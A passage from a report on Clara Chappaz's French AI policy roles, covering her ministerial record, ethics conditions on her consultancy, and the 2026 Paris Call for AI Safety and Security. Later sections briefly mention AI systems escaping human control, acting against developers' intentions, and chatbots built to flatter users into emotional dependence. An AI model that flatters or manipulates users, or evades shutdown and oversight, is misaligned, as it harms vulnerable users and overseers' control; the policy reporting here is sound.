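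Chappaz said very little about catastrophic risk. She did not raise loss of control or AI-enabled biological attacks at the two hearings, although the Bengio report had covered both weeks before, and the MPs did not ask about them. She addressed AI safety more directly in 2026, after leaving the government.

Her position on regulation was consistent. In autumn 2024 she called it a tool that serves freedom and "not an end in itself". In March 2025 she said that only the uses of technology can be good or bad, and that the AI Act rightly regulates uses. She promised to apply the act in a way that favoured innovation. She was warmer about the act before the defence committee, where she said Europeans could be proud of having banned certain practices.

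Her account of the AI Act leaves out its important rules for general-purpose models, which apply alongside its rules for particular uses. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. These duties began to apply in August 2025, while she was in office, and are the part of the act that comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk.

She also got two details wrong before the Assemblée nationale's defence committee. She said that the AI Act bans the use of AI images to manipulate information, but it requires only a label for most deepfakes. When the Socialist MP Marie Récalde asked whether France was developing lethal autonomous weapons, Chappaz replied by describing the act, which does not apply to military systems.

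She supported open models, which others can download and adapt, mainly as a way to spread access. She presented Current AI to MPs in those terms and did not discuss whether open models might be easier to misuse.

European independence mattered more to her. She told the defence committee that Nvidia had a near-monopoly in AI chips, that half of the world's semiconductor production depended on one Taiwanese company, and that European suppliers had only 13% of the cloud market. She wanted the state to keep its most sensitive data with providers that meet SecNumCloud, a strict French security standard, while helping European companies grow. She also wanted a similar standard for the whole EU and thought other governments were starting to accept the idea.

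In practice, Chappaz accepted a good deal of dependence on foreign companies and investors. Arnaud Le Gall, a left-wing MP, complained that Mistral AI had allied itself with Microsoft, and that the Emirati fund behind €50 billion of the promised data centres was also investing in Stargate, OpenAI's huge American project. Chappaz replied that Mistral needed distributors and that France needed computing power, whoever paid for it. She also defended the education ministry's renewed contract with Microsoft, saying that it mainly covered software and that sensitive data stayed on the ministry's own servers. But she admitted that the state depended on Microsoft's programs and that alternatives would take time. Her position was reasonable for a country that can't yet replace its suppliers, but far more modest than her constant talk of "sovereignty" suggested.

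### The end of her term

Some of her last acts concerned advice on AI. On 4 September 2025 the government amended the rules of its digital advisory council, now called the CIANum. This independent body, attached to the minister for AI, studies AI's effects on society and the economy. The same day she countersigned a decree appointing members of a national ethics committee (Journal officiel, *Décret du 4 septembre 2025 portant nomination au Comité consultatif national*, 2025).

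Four days later Bayrou lost a confidence vote. Chappaz stayed on as a caretaker until 5 October, when Sébastien Lecornu formed a government without her. Naïma Moutchou took over AI along with the civil service and held the post for a week. The AI portfolio then went to Anne Le Hénanff. In March, as an MP on the defence committee, Le Hénanff had told Chappaz that three lines about AI in the national strategic review were no longer enough.

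## Ambassador and presidential adviser, from December 2025

When Chappaz left the government, she planned to become a consultant. On 7 November 2025 she asked the HATVP to approve a one-person limited company called ysia, which would advise businesses and public bodies on strategy, innovation, communication, crisis management and many other subjects. She became an ambassador six days before the authority answered on 16 December.

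### The HATVP's opinion on her company

A former French minister who wants paid work in a company within three years of leaving office must first consult the HATVP. The authority checks for ethical problems, foreign influence and the risk of a criminal conflict of interest, and its *Délibération n° 2025-388* (2025) covers all three.

Under the penal code, a former minister faces three years in prison and a €200,000 fine for working for, advising or investing in a private company that they supervised, signed contracts with or helped the state take decisions about in the previous three years. The same applies to other companies closely tied to it. Chappaz could not have had such dealings with ysia, which did not exist yet, but she might have had them with her future clients, and the authority told her to choose them with particular caution.

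On ethics, the HATVP saw nothing in the plan that cast doubt on her conduct as a minister. It worried that she might approach officials she used to work with, for herself or for a client, or sell advice to the departments she used to call on. It found no risk of foreign influence but asked her to stay vigilant.

It therefore approved the company on conditions that bind her. As a consultant she may not:

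- work for or invest in any company that the penal code puts off limits;
- sell services to the departments she had at her disposal, or lobby them, until 23 December 2027 for those of her first post and 5 October 2028 for those of her second;
- approach ministers who served alongside her, or her own former advisers, while they hold public posts, for three years after they stopped working together.

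The HATVP also asked her to consult it, for three years after leaving office, before taking on a client or a stake in AI or digital technology. This is not a condition, but it covers the companies most likely to want advice from a former AI minister.

The authority assessed ysia only against her time in government. Under the rules on second jobs for public servants, her superiors had to decide whether she could run it while serving as an ambassador. The bans apply only to her consulting, so they don't prevent her from dealing with the same ministers and departments on the state's behalf. It is unclear whether she ever set the company up.

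### Declared interests

Chappaz's two 2025 declarations list investments relevant to her official responsibilities. In both she reported 162,776 shares in Vestiaire Collective, worth €74,877, and a €135,940 holding in the investment firm Felix Capital. The amounts are identical in February and November, so they are probably not fresh valuations.

The form she signed on 17 November, which the HATVP has published, lists shares worth about €98,000 in five companies that don't appear in her February declaration: Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. Neither form gives purchase dates, and she signed the second one six weeks after leaving office, so they don't show whether she owned these shares while she was a minister.

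Neither form mentions a rule requiring her to stay out of decisions about any of these companies. But the French government records ministers' recusals separately, so this is only weak evidence that no such rule existed.

### Ambassador for digital affairs and AI

France already had an ambassador for digital affairs. In July 2025 the think tank Renaissance Numérique asked in *Quel ambassadeur pour le numérique en 2025 ?* how to strengthen the role and secure its remit for the years ahead. The decree of 10 December that appointed Chappaz added artificial intelligence to the title, as the government had done with the ministerial post in 2024.

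Chappaz now worked at the foreign ministry and spoke for France abroad. Anne Le Hénanff was responsible for domestic AI policy, and Chappaz no longer oversaw Osez l'IA, the cybersecurity bill or the copyright talks.

There was a lot of AI diplomacy in 2026. India hosted the next AI summit in February, and France held the G7 presidency. At the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June, heads of state and government met the leaders of AI laboratories. The UN held its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July. Diplomats prepare such meetings and leaders announce the results, so it is hard to tell how much Chappaz contributed to them.

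An initiative launched in Geneva while Chappaz was still ambassador was close to her earlier work. Global Issues' *New coalition puts children's rights at the centre of the AI age* (2026) describes an alliance of governments, UN agencies, technology companies, charities and teachers that starts from the Convention on the Rights of the Child. As a minister, Chappaz had wanted Europe to organise the protection of children online. The coalition attempted this more widely, though the similarity doesn't make it her project.

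### Adviser at the Élysée

She held the post for just over eight months. The diplomat Adrien Abecassis succeeded her on 24 August 2026, a month after Les Echos reported that she was joining Macron's staff. FW.MEDIA describes her as adviser on digital affairs, AI and attracting investors. Her brief also includes digital sovereignty and the protection of minors.

She dealt with largely the same subjects as a minister, and with the same tension between them. Foreign investors can pay for the data centres France wants, but relying on them does little for its independence. In 2025 Chappaz defended Emirati money and American software on practical grounds while calling for European alternatives. As an adviser, she has to help Macron pursue both foreign investment and independence.

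As minister, Chappaz had opened talks on AI, copyright and payment in June 2025. These questions were evidently still unresolved more than a year later, when Perreau reported the appointment, because the government was hoping to restart talks between technology companies and rights holders after the summer.

The job may not last long, because Macron's second and final term ends in May 2027 and the next president will choose new advisers.

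### The Paris Call

On 21 September 2026, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that France had not signed. Macron produced his own declaration seven weeks later.

He held a meeting on AI safety on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About fifty people took part, many by video. According to the Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026), they included the leaders of eight other states, the American treasury secretary, Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of seven AI companies, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI. The Élysée presented the meeting as a continuation of the one in Évian.

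The result was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The full text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), contains three main commitments. Governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models (the most capable ones) and managing their risks, and will publish any findings that are not sensitive. Each accepts accountability according to its role. They will also share information about serious incidents and warning signs.

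Developers made some more specific promises:

- to disclose what their models can do, their limits and their known risks;
- to support testing by qualified outsiders, "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk";
- to have ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use.

Governments, for their part, promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognised that the law must settle who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage.

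This is a marked change from the AI Action Summit of February 2025, where Bouverot kept loss of human control off the agenda, saying there was no evidence of such a risk. The Paris Call explicitly names that risk, along with AI models that behave in ways their developers did not intend, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

In the text, the developers also acknowledge that people can strip the safeguards from a model, a problem Chappaz had passed over when she promoted open models to MPs. They want to address it without losing the benefits of models that anyone can download. The shutdown mechanism they promise does not help much here, since a company can't switch off copies that others are already running.

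Far fewer states signed than in 2025. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The Dutch list the next day added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Britain had refused to sign the 2025 statement, and Chappaz had told MPs she hoped to win it over. The French declaration it has now joined is a different text that says much more about security.

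OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI were among the companies that signed. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, is on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). A common framework for frontier models will have large gaps without them.

The French safety group CeSIA complained, with some justification, that the declaration is too weak. Stanciuc observed that the signatories set no shared limits on risk, meaning no level of danger at which all of them would have to stop. The text also contains no deadlines or penalties. The signatories commit to sharing information about serious incidents, but they leave open whether they need a new mechanism for cooperating on them. The promise to follow strict safety standards depends on national authorities having such standards and enforcing them.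 Still, outsiders can later hold a company to a public promise to build shutdown mechanisms, and the 2025 statement contained no comparable promise.

Chappaz was Macron's adviser on AI at the time, so she may well have worked on the declaration. Its published versions list the signatories but not the officials who drafted or negotiated it, so they don't show whether she contributed.

### Children and the expert report

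The forum's second day was mostly about children. Loupia (2026), in *Chatbots, jouets connectés*, quoted Macron as telling Les Echos that if some uses of AI put children at risk, "then it must be banned". That day the Geneva coalition presented the Élysée's *Charte d'engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026), which contains common principles and a joint commitment to independent research. Two annexes cover how to organise the research, evaluate AI products and communicate the results.

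The aim, according to the Élysée's *9ème édition du Forum de Paris sur la Paix* (2026), is to guarantee that AI tools meant for children are tested and evaluated beforehand. Testing only those tools would miss the chatbots made for adults that children also use. OpenAI signed the charter and, in *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*, pledged $2 million to the coalition's research network. The money should help researchers develop better measures of harm, but a network that depends on AI companies for funding will need firm guarantees of independence. At the forum, dozens of countries signed a declaration on protecting children from AI, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026).

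Macron also received an expert report that day, *Protéger sans empêcher* ("Protecting without preventing"), on how generative AI can exploit people's vulnerabilities. Le Hénanff had commissioned it on 20 February 2026 from the CIANum, the advisory council whose rules the government had revised in Chappaz's last weeks as minister. According to the Élysée's *Remise du rapport de la Commission d'experts « IA générative et vulnérabilités »* (2026), nine experts, led by the AI researcher Serena Villata and the psychiatrists Raphaël Gaillard and Amine Benyamina, held 55 hearings and made 18 recommendations.

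The experts worried most that people hand over more and more of their thinking to chatbots, that they become emotionally dependent on systems that flatter them and imitate a human companion, and that cheap deepfakes make online abuse worse, mainly for women. They considered minors especially vulnerable, and the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique's *Protéger sans empêcher* reports that 92% of teenagers admit to spending more time on these tools than they would like.

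The council cites MIT researchers for the claim that writing with a chatbot reduces "cognitive range" by 55%. This seems to refer to a small experiment that recorded brain activity while people wrote essays, which can't show a lasting loss of ability. The Élysée says a quarter of French people have fears about generative AI, but that figure looks too low. The council puts distrust at 25% among users and 75% among non-users. France has 33 million users, so the national figure would be much higher than a quarter.

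The experts think users and their families should not bear the burden of protection, so they aim their main proposals at companies. Xinhua's *France : des experts recommandent de mieux encadrer l'IA générative* (2026) lists strict limits on flattery and human-like behaviour, which developers would have to build in from the start. It also lists a risk assessment by specialists from several fields before any generative AI product for the general public goes on sale. The experts also want AI lessons from an early age and a rapid government response to manipulated information.

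The assessment before sale would be the most demanding of these, and France probably couldn't impose it alone, because European law already governs the sale of AI systems across the single market. It also fits poorly with what Chappaz told MPs in March 2025, that only the uses of a technology can be good or bad, because the experts complain that companies design flattery into their products before anyone uses them.
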